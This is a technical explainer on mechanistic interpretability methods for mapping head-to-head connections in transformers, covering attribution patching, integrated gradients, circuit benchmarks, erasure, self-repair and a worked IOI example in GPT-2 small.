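Patching every head-to-head connection takes 28,512 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and about 1.5 million in Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. Patching smaller units, such as neurons, takes far more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

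Gradients let us estimate all these connections from a handful of runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned this idea into edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

### From an intervention to a gradient

Let $m$ be the number to explain, such as the logit difference between two names. Path patching adds $w'_i - w_i$, the change in the source's write, to the target's input at position $i$ and measures how much $m$ changes. If the change is small, $m$ responds almost linearly:

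$$m(x + w' - w) - m(x) \;\approx\; \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x$ is the target's input, and the gradient $\partial m / \partial x_i$ includes only influence that passes through the target. For a single channel (query, key or value), it includes only influence through that channel.

The first factor depends only on the source and the second only on the target, so one forward pass on each prompt gives all the differences and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The backward pass computes how $m$ would change with a tiny change in each activation. Each connection's score is then the dot product of its two factors. This estimates the direct effect, with the heads and MLPs between source and target held fixed.

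### Measuring the target head instead of the answer

To estimate how the target itself responds, instead of how much it affects the answer, one can set $m$ to something inside the target, such as its attention score $s_{ij}$. With the normalization factor fixed, the estimate for the query channel is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,(w'_i - w_i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j.$$

The gradient estimate is exact when the source affects only the query, because the score is linear in the query when the keys are fixed. It can be wrong when the source affects both the query and the key. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one input supplies an entire query of 12 and an entire key of 15. Removing the input lowers their product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the product once through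 the query and again through the key.

Edin and colleagues divide such gradients by two, which makes the shares of all components add up to the whole score. A component's share is still not the same as the effect of removing that component. In the earlier example with a query of 3 + 1 and a key of 2 + 4, the source's share would be 11, but removing the source lowers the product by 18.

Gradients also save less computation here than they do for the answer, because each target has its own $m$ and needs its own backward pass. A single run with the source's output replaced gives its exact total effect on every later head, and direct effects take even less computation. Exact measurement is therefore often practical for mapping one source head's effects. Gradients are more useful for finding which of many sources, positions or features feed one target, or for following each connection through to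 the answer.

If $m$ is the squared distance between the target's patched and clean outputs, every source gets a score of zero, because $m$ is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues warn of the same problem with KL divergence, a common measure of how far the model's predictions have moved. Using a signed quantity for $m$, such as an attention score or the output along a fixed direction, avoids this problem.

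### When the target is saturated

Suppose a target head attends to two tokens, with scores of 5 and 0. The first token gets an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5+1) = 0.993$. If one source supplies the entire 5, removing it lowers the weight to 0.5, a drop of 0.49.

The derivative of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.0066 here. Multiplying this by 5 gives a predicted drop of only 0.03, about a fifteenth of the true value. The estimate is also wrong when we start from the altered run, where the derivative is 0.25 and the predicted change is 1.25, larger than any attention weight can be.

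Integrated gradients reduce the error, and ACC++ uses them for the same reason. Averaging the derivative over five points, at scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, gives an estimate of 0.37. Another option is a second-order correction, which also uses the gradient's rate of change.

| Method | Estimated drop in attention |
|---|---|
| Gradient on the clean run | 0.03 |
| Gradient on the altered run | 1.25 |
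| Integrated gradients, five points | 0.37 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.12 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.49 |
| True value | 0.49 |

For attention, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly with the changed query or key, and use gradients only for the steps after it. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this method missed far fewer important queries and keys than ranking by gradients alone. If the measured quantity is the target head's attention pattern, no further approximation is needed after the softmax.

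### What integrated gradients cost

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients:

$$\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)^{\top}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{K}(e - e')}$$

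where $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and the altered prompt. They use $K = 5$, which costs about five times as much as EAP.

Blending the prompts changes every component at once, so even with many steps the result may not equal the effect of changing one connection. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores always correlated better with exact patching than EAP scores did, with coefficients above 0.8. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently lower, and EAP matched the exact ranking of all edges better. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges.

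One can instead move a single head's output along the path and leave the rest of the model alone. The estimate then converges to that head's true effect, but each head needs its own series of runs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Their alternative, the second-order correction, takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours with one step.

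The comparison of methods covers the five components with the largest true effects on the answer. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
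| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |

Five steps nearly eliminate the error on IOI in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, the change between prompts is so large that a single second-order step makes the estimate worse. For factual recall, the error stays near 50% with every method, so the sizes of those effects have to be measured with interventions.

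### Effects that cancel or hide each other

A second kind of error occurs when a source's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the total to 0.1, so an important source seems to have almost no effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce this error by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results. This requires an extra backward pass per layer, and it helps less when the estimates are averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

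Sometimes even the exact effect of an intervention is misleading. Edin and colleagues describe a head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens with identical values. Removing either token's score shifts attention to the other token and leaves the head's output unchanged. The gradient and the effect of removing one score are therefore both zero, although removing both scores would change the output. Measuring the attention pattern as well as the output would reveal the shift.

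Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several scores together. It computes the softmax derivative as if attention were spread more evenly. Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than the plain gradient in 12 of 13 tests, but they measured accuracy against the effects of changing one component at a time, which GIM doesn't try to estimate.

### Comparisons of edge-finding methods

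Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the most widely used comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). It builds circuits of different sizes from each method's ranking and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's logit difference that it preserves, with zero set at the logit difference when every component is replaced. The circuit–model distance is the area between 1 and the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so lower is better.

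| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

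Averaged over all eleven combinations of model and task, EAP-IG scores 0.068 and EAP 0.075, so integrated gradients help only slightly. The choice of replacement activations can matter more. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scores 0.03 with activations from an altered prompt and 0.29 with average activations. However, the benchmark also uses altered prompts to test the circuits, which favours them in this comparison.

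Exact patching does badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could run it on only a smaller number of examples. Patching edges one at a time also does not show what happens when many edges change together, as they do in a circuit test.

Small circuits have little effect on the distance, because it weights all circuit sizes equally. Circuits with up to 3% of the edges account for only 3% of the area. In GPT-2 small, 3% is about 1,000 of 32,491 edges, and Hanna and colleagues studied circuits up to about that size. On IOI, their EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. A method can therefore do very well on the benchmark and still choose the wrong few dozen connections.

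Missing a single edge can ruin a small circuit. EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement failed completely until they included 1,000 edges, partly because EAP ranked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low.

Later methods change how the gradient is computed or replace it. Edin and colleagues report that EAP with GIM performs best on the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which uses modified rules to pass importance backward through the model. The paper finds that RelP works well for edges between heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1.

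### Removing heads before patching

Another way to save computation is to patch fewer heads. Accelerated Path Patching, which Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, introduced, works in four steps:

1. Score each head by the size of its weights and activations, and remove the lowest-scoring heads until performance is about to drop sharply.
2. Do the same with the *difference* between activations on the clean and altered prompts, so that heads that respond the same way to both get low scores.
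3. Keep every head that survived at least one of the two rounds.
4. Run ordinary path patching on those heads.

The first three steps remove 56% of heads on average, and the whole method takes 60–93% less computation than full path patching. But path patching can't recover a head that an earlier step removed. Across five tasks, the method found on average 78% of the heads that full path patching finds in GPT-2 small, but only 54% in GPT-2 large and 58% in Qwen2.5-7B.

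The resulting circuits preserved about 70% of the logit difference on average, compared with 75% for full path patching. Several different circuits can perform about equally well, so some of the missing heads may be replaceable. But a missing head is still an error if the goal is to find which later heads respond to a particular source.

### Consistency and specificity

A connection that ranks high on one task may be important on every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLPs by EAP-IG score. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

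These circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, 88.6% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. But they were not specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were less consistent but more specific. Only 3.9% of the selected neurons belonged to the shared circuit, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit did.

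Much of the overlap comes from MLPs, which made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and only three of them were heads. One of these heads, L4H10, mostly attends to the start of the text. To find head-to-head connections that matter for a particular task, it makes sense to rank them separately from MLP connections and compare their scores on that task with their scores on an unrelated one.

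The choice of method also affects which components a circuit includes. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A component that only one method finds therefore needs an independent test. Li and Subramani tested components rather than edges, so connections between the same heads could be more task-specific than the heads themselves.

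### Choosing candidates and checking them

A gradient ranking is good enough for choosing a shortlist of connections, provided the shortlist is long. Testing those connections with interventions will reveal any that scored too high, but it will miss any that scored too low to be included.

For example, Zhang and Wang found that L4H11 ranks 7th among heads in GPT-2 small by its true effect on IOI but 27th by gradient, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. (They call it a duplicate-token head, but it is a previous-token head.) A shortlist based on the gradient ranking would need at least 27 heads to include it.

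Their reliability score helps find such cases without an intervention. It divides the size of the second-order correction by the size of the gradient estimate. L4H11 scores 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, scores above that threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but 64% of the flagged components were false alarms.

When the number of interventions is limited, checking a sample from across the whole ranking can be better than checking only the highest scores, because a large effect doesn't necessarily have a large estimation error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use some of their interventions on such a sample, then add its median error to every estimate they did not check. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared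 with using the same amount of computation to check the highest scores. They tested only single components, so the gain for connections between heads is unknown.

Interventions are needed to establish the size or sign of a connection, or to determine which of two close candidates is stronger. They are also needed when the target's attention is nearly saturated on either prompt. The hardest claim to support is that a source has no other important targets, because it covers every connection that nobody checked. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components and using the results to set a statistical upper limit on any effect the ranking missed. The limit can fail if effects within a group cancel, so it is safest to repeat the test with different groups.

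## Reading a map over several layers

All the methods so far score one connection at a time. To follow a source head's influence across several layers, we have to chain those connections into routes. How we chain them depends on what the map's nodes and edges represent.

### Nodes, edges, signs and thickness

Each node in the map is usually a head, with its effects added up over all token positions. The map can therefore show routes that do not exist in the model. Suppose a source changes what L7H9 writes at "store", but L9H9 responds only to what L7H9 writes at the final "to". The map then has an edge into L7H9 and an edge from L7H9 to L9H9, even though the source has no effect on L9H9 through L7H9. Giving each head a separate node at each position avoids this but makes the map much larger.

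An edge can skip layers. For example, the edge from L3H0 to L7H9 crosses layers 4, 5 and 6 without involving any component in them. Some diagrams instead show the residual stream as a node at each layer and connect each node to the next. There, the same edge appears as a line through several nodes, but this does not mean that the layers in between processed the signal.

The sign of an edge depends on the quantity the researcher measured. For example, an S-inhibition head lowers L9H9's attention to the first "John". Its edge to L9H9 is negative if the map measures attention to "John", and positive if it measures attention to "Mary" minus attention to "John". Composition scores and Projection Kernels are never negative, so a map drawn from them cannot show that two routes cancel.

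An edge's thickness or darkness shows the size of its score, often on a scale specific to the drawing. Yamagiwa and colleagues divide each score by the maximum before setting an edge's opacity, so the strongest edge looks equally dark in every diagram, even one where its score is barely above chance.

### Adding up the routes

In a linear model, the effect of a route is the product of its edges, and the total effect is the sum over all routes. Suppose a source affects head A by 0.5 (raising the source by one unit raises A by half a unit), A affects head B by 0.4, and the source affects B directly by −0.1. The total effect on B is

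$$-0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = +0.1.$$

Raising the source raises B, although the direct edge is negative.

This only works if every edge is a direct effect. If the edge from the source to B were already the total effect of +0.1, adding the route through A would count that route twice and give +0.3. The matrix Rai and Ganguly measured for their jet classifier contains total effects, so its entries cannot be chained this way.

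For a whole map, let $E$ be the matrix of direct effects, with one row per target and one column per source. The matrix of total effects is

$$T = E + E^2 + E^3 + \dots = (I - E)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $E^k$ contains the routes with exactly $k$ hops. The series ends because every hop leads to a later layer. In GPT-2 small, no route between heads can have more than 11 hops.

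The number of routes between two heads grows quickly with the number of layers between them. Three layers of 12 heads separate L3H0 from L7H9. In each layer, a route can pass through one head or skip the layer, which gives 13³ = 2,197 routes that use only heads, including the direct route. From L3H0 to L9H9, there are 13⁵ = 371,293. If we also distinguish whether a route enters each intermediate head through its query, key or value, the 2,197 routes become 37³ = 50,653. Routes that pass through MLPs would add to all of these counts.

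The matrix formula gives the total effect without listing the routes, but a drawing of only the thickest edges leaves out most routes. If each of the 2,196 indirect routes from L3H0 to L7H9 had an effect of 0.0001, their effects would add up to about 0.22, which would outweigh a direct edge of −0.1.

### Why products of scores fail

Multiplying scores can give the wrong answer even when everything is linear, because heads pass on vectors rather than single numbers. A source may change A's output along one direction while B reads A's output only along a perpendicular one. Both edges are then strong, but the route carries nothing. Multiplying the matrices that describe the two hops, instead of their scores, gives the right answer.

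Softmax makes the effect of one route depend on the others. Suppose a target can attend to two tokens with equal scores, and a source can raise the first token's score by 3 through head A and by another 3 through head C. Either route alone raises the first token's attention weight from 0.50 to 0.95. Both together raise it only to 0.998, so the separate effects add up to nearly twice the combined effect. If we instead start with both routes active and remove one at a time, each removal lowers the weight by only 0.045, and the separate effects add up to less than a fifth of the combined effect.

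Normalization has a similar effect because each route changes the factor that rescales all the others. An MLP neuron may activate only when two routes both contribute to its input, in which case neither route has any effect alone.

Patching a single component does not avoid the problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of a component also includes interaction effects, which depend on the state of the other components. In the IOI circuit, these effects hide some components and inflate the importance of others. The paper also shows that changing the estimator or the unit of analysis fails in predictable ways.

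A product of scores is useful for finding candidate routes. To measure a route, one has to patch along all of it by replacing the source's output only in A's input and then inserting the resulting change in A's output only into B's input.

### Patterns with more than one explanation

A few arrangements of edges recur in these maps, and each has an obvious interpretation that can be wrong.

| Pattern | Obvious interpretation | Alternative | Check |
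|---|---|---|---|
| Many edges leave an early head | A broadcaster, whose output many later heads use | The head writes along a direction that most heads share | Patch the head into each target separately |
| One edge enters a middle head and another leaves it | A relay, which passes the signal on | The head receives one signal and sends a different one | Hold the middle head at its clean output and see whether the last head still responds |
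| Many edges enter a late head | A collector, which combines several signals | The sources all send the same signal | Remove the sources one at a time, then together |
| A late head responds strongly to the source | The main user of the source's output | The head reacts to changes in between, removes the source's output or compensates for its loss | Freeze everything in between, then freeze the late head itself |

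In Wang's map, the layer-0 heads of GPT-2 small appear to broadcast to the end of the network. They couple strongly to the heads of layers 10 and 11 and to the unembedding matrix, but overlap less than chance with the heads of layers 1 to 7. Their outputs may match the late heads partly because they resemble token embeddings, since layer-0 heads have little else to read. The heads and neurons of every layer read the embeddings more than chance predicts, and the neurons do so more strongly with depth.

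### Biases in the drawing

A head's layer limits how many edges it can have. In GPT-2 small, a layer-0 head has 132 possible target heads and a layer-10 head has 12. If the layer-0 head has 20 outgoing edges and the layer-10 head has six, the layer-0 head looks like the broadcaster, although it reaches 15% of its possible targets and the layer-10 head reaches 50%. Similarly, late heads look like collectors because more heads come before them. Dividing each head's edge count by its number of possible edges corrects for this bias.

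The residual stream's norm also tends to grow with depth, so normalization shrinks an early head's write more at a late target than at an early one. If later heads write correspondingly larger vectors, a map based on the raw norm of writes will make late sources look stronger, while a map based on normalized inputs will make connections across many layers look weak. Comparisons between sources that feed the same target are safer.

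The number of edges drawn is also a choice. Yamagiwa and colleagues draw the top 20 per channel, which is 60 of 28,512, or 0.2%. Wang's procedure selects 3.7%. Drawing a fixed number per channel makes all three channels look equally well connected, whether or not their top scores are exceptional. A missing edge means only that its score fell below the cut-off. For instance, when Pythia-2.8B completes a long piece of code, many connections between tokens in the relevant function definition are individually weak, so a drawing of the ten strongest connections could omit all of them.

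Averaging over prompts causes a further problem once we chain edges, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products:

| | Source → A | A → B | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, half the prompts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1, other half | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 1, average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (product of averages: 0.25) |
| Case 2, half the prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 2, other half | −1 | −1 | 1 |
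| Case 2, average | 0 | 0 | 1 (product of averages: 0) |

The averaged map shows a route in case 1 that never carries anything and misses a route in case 2 that works on every prompt. It is therefore better to multiply the edges on each prompt before averaging.

### Erasure

A head can respond strongly to a source because it removes what the source wrote. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this with a toy model in which a component contributes $x$ to an output $y$, and the rest of the network responds with $f$:

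$$y = x + f$$

With erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always zero. With self-repair, $f$ is zero when $x$ has its normal value and replaces $x$ when it is missing. In both cases, changing $x$ has a direct effect on $y$ but no total effect.

The small language model gelu-4l, which has four layers, contains a clear example of erasure by attention heads. To track how much of an earlier write is still in the stream, one can use the projection ratio

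$$\frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}$$

where $b$ is the source's write and $a$ is either the stream at a later point or the output of another head. Suppose the source writes (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 5). The ratio is 1, so the whole write is present. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), that head's own ratio is −0.9 and the stream's ratio falls to 0.1.

In gelu-4l, the projection ratio for L0H2's write stays close to 1 from layer 0 to the end of layer 1, then falls close to 0 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those heads, L2H2 to L2H7, write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and the median of their combined projection ratios over 300 prompts is −0.90. Subtracting L0H2's output only from the value inputs of the layer-2 heads stops most of the removal, so the heads are responding to L0H2's write and do not oppose it by coincidence.

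A map of this model could show six strong value-channel edges from L0H2 into layer 2. Much of the six receiving heads' response is to delete L0H2's information, so a strong edge doesn't necessarily mean that a head uses that information. In an exact split of the layer-3 heads' input, L0H2 contributes its full write and the six layer-2 heads contribute a nearly equal and opposite one, so two apparently strong influences almost cancel.

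The same problem affects direct contributions to the output. On four prompts chosen to show the problem, L0H2 appeared to contribute substantially to the right answer. Replacing its input with unrelated text left this contribution unchanged, so it could not have depended on the prompts' content. Over about 30,000 token positions, L0H2's contribution to the logit difference correlated at −0.72 with the contribution the six heads derived from its write.

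Whole layers do something similar in many larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine between these vectors was about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the later layer removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. This opposition did not appear between layers further apart.

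In Llama 3.1 8B, the later layer removes some directions almost completely and reinforces others, so the average doesn't show these opposite responses. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. The number of corrections per token rises by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context, so a map made from short prompts may understate that number.

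They found no such pattern in GPT-2, where researchers have tested most head-to-head maps. A head's write that reaches a much later layer intact in GPT-2 small could be partly lost by the next layer in Llama 3. But their measurements cover whole layers, including MLPs, so they do not show how much of any one head's write is lost.

### Self-repair

Removing a source can also increase a later head's contribution. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers in the IOI circuit, backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues guessed that this was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues later found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

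"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". On each prompt, it replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how this changed every later layer's direct effect on the top answer. In the paper's examples, replacing one attention layer's output made another attention layer, usually a couple of layers later, contribute more. The contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed.

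Late MLPs also contributed to the recovery. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that answer was removed. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. These experiments removed whole layers, so they do not show which heads compensated.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of self-repair to normalization. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. A component can therefore seem to compensate for the missing head without changing its own output.

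Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method for finding the heads that take over:

1. Remove a candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output distribution changes.
2. Remove the known primary heads, here the three name movers.
3. Remove the candidate as well, and measure the additional change.
4. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 3. A backup head should have a large positive score.

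On the IOI prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model and 76–77% for measuring importance only after removing the name movers. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method's accuracy fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalization factors fixed raised the original 94% to 98%, so rescaling does not explain the result.

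A map made from the intact model can miss backup heads because they score low there. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. More prompts help only if the backup is active on some of them.

A map made by ablation has the reverse risk. A backup head can rank among the most responsive targets even though it does little with the source's signal in normal operation. Freezing the target at its intact output helps to distinguish a backup from a head that normally uses the signal. Suppose removing the source lowers the logit difference from 10 to 8. If also freezing the target lowers it to 7, the target was compensating for the loss. If freezing the target raises it to 9, the target was passing on part of the loss. An erasing head can behave like a backup in this test, but it has a negative projection ratio in the intact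 model.

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight known backups, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads their method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, so the known list of backups is probably incomplete. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, although this result varied widely. The evidence is weaker outside this example. In 11 of 12 tests on several mechanisms, the scores correlated positively with how much each head compensated, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

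A documented backup head's output may stay the same when the heads it backs up are removed. The backups L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third, so removing the name movers cannot change what these backups write to the residual stream. Their effect on the answer can still grow, through the final normalization or through later heads that read their output.

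### Diagrams of flow between tokens

Some widely used diagrams look like maps of a model's internal connections but do not show which head reads which. Attention rollout, for example, estimates how much each input token contributes to each later position. It averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer, mixes the average with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results over the layers:

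$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(L)} + I\right) \cdots \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(2)} + I\right)\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(1)} + I\right)$$

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present a tool that draws the flow as a Sankey diagram, a chart in which wider bands stand for larger amounts. It works backwards from the output and divides the flow at each layer according to the lengths of the vectors. The share that goes to the attention block is

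$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert + \lVert x \rVert}$$

where $\delta$ is the combined write of all heads in the layer and $x$ is the stream before it. If their lengths are 3 and 9, attention gets 25%. The tool then divides this 25% among the earlier tokens according to the average attention of all heads.

Averaging over heads hides which head attended to which token. If one head attends only to "Mary" and another only to "John", each token gets half of the flow, and swapping the two heads' roles changes nothing. Measuring flow by vector length also leaves out direction, so an attention block that cancels a third of the stream gets the same 25% as one that adds new information with a vector of the same length. The tool can weight flows by how similar the decoded token predictions are, but this still does not distinguish the individual heads.

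These diagrams are more useful for choosing positions to study. Another way to build a token map is to cut the attention between two positions in every head and measure the effect on the answer. For an IOI sentence in GPT-2 small, this recovers most of the expected connections, including the one from the second "John" to the final "to". Finding out whether L7H9 or L8H6 carries that connection still requires measuring individual heads.

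### A worked example: L3H0 to L7H9 to L9H9

In this chain, L3H0 writes the position of the first "John" into the stream at the second "John". L7H9 moves this information to the final "to" through its value channel. L9H9 then reads it through its query and attends less to the first "John".

Evidence from both weights and interventions supports the first hop. Merullo and colleagues found that components 1 and 2 of L3H0 match component 6 of L7H9 far better than L3H0's other components do. On random text, these two components also separate repeated tokens from new ones. Wang and colleagues used path patching to replace L3H0's output in the values of the S-inhibition heads, which lowered the logit difference. The S-inhibition heads also give the second "John" 51% of their attention on average, so they can read what L3H0 writes there.

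But Wang and colleagues patched into all four S-inhibition heads together, not into L7H9 alone. They also found that L3H0 has the opposite effect through the keys of these heads. A map with one edge per pair of heads would add the opposing effects of the two channels, which could make the connection look weak.

It is clearer that L3H0 sends a signal than what the signal contains. Wang and colleagues did not check whether its OV matrix copies position information. They did replace the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had longer openings but the same distance between the two "John" tokens. The logit difference rose only from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal probably describes that distance rather than an absolute position.

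Merullo and colleagues added vectors along L3H0's two directions at "Mary" or at the first "John", and this could change which name L9H9 avoided. L3H0 normally writes its signal at the second "John", so the experiment shows that the later heads can use such a signal, but not that L3H0 normally supplies it by this route.

More kinds of evidence support the second hop. Component 6 of L7H9 matches L9H9's query weights, and deleting it reduces L9H9's preference for "Mary" over the first "John". Franco and Crovella's traces of single forward passes also identify L7H9 as a source for L9H9. Path patching confirms that L7H9 affects the name movers' queries, but again only for the three name movers together. Deleting the component does not isolate the direct hop either, because the deletion can also change the outputs of layer 8's heads and MLP.

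The hops from L3H0 to L7H9 and from L7H9 to L9H9 are each well supported, but L7H9 also receives signals from L0H1 and the induction heads, and could be passing on those instead of L3H0's. The best evidence that the two hops connect is that component 6 of L7H9 reads along the directions that L3H0 writes and writes along a direction that L9H9 reads. This evidence still comes from weights, so the complete route needs to be tested with its own intervention.

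| Claim | Experiment | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| L3H0 feeds L7H9's value | Replace L3H0's write at the second "John" in L7H9's value input only | L7H9's output along component 6 does not change |
| L7H9 feeds L9H9's query | Replace L7H9's write at "to" in L9H9's query input only, with layers 7 and 8 otherwise frozen | L9H9's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" does not fall |
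| L3H0's signal reaches L9H9 through L7H9 | Make the first replacement, then insert only the resulting change in L7H9's output into L9H9's query | L9H9's preference does not fall, although both single hops pass their tests |

Each experiment should use sentences with both name orders, with results reported separately for each order, because the signals that enter L9H9's query can have opposite directions. The replacement should come from a sentence in which no name repeats.

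If the model still answered "Mary" after L3H0 was removed, that would not refute any of these claims. L0H1 and the induction heads supply similar position information to the S-inhibition heads, and backup heads can compensate for a failure of the name movers.
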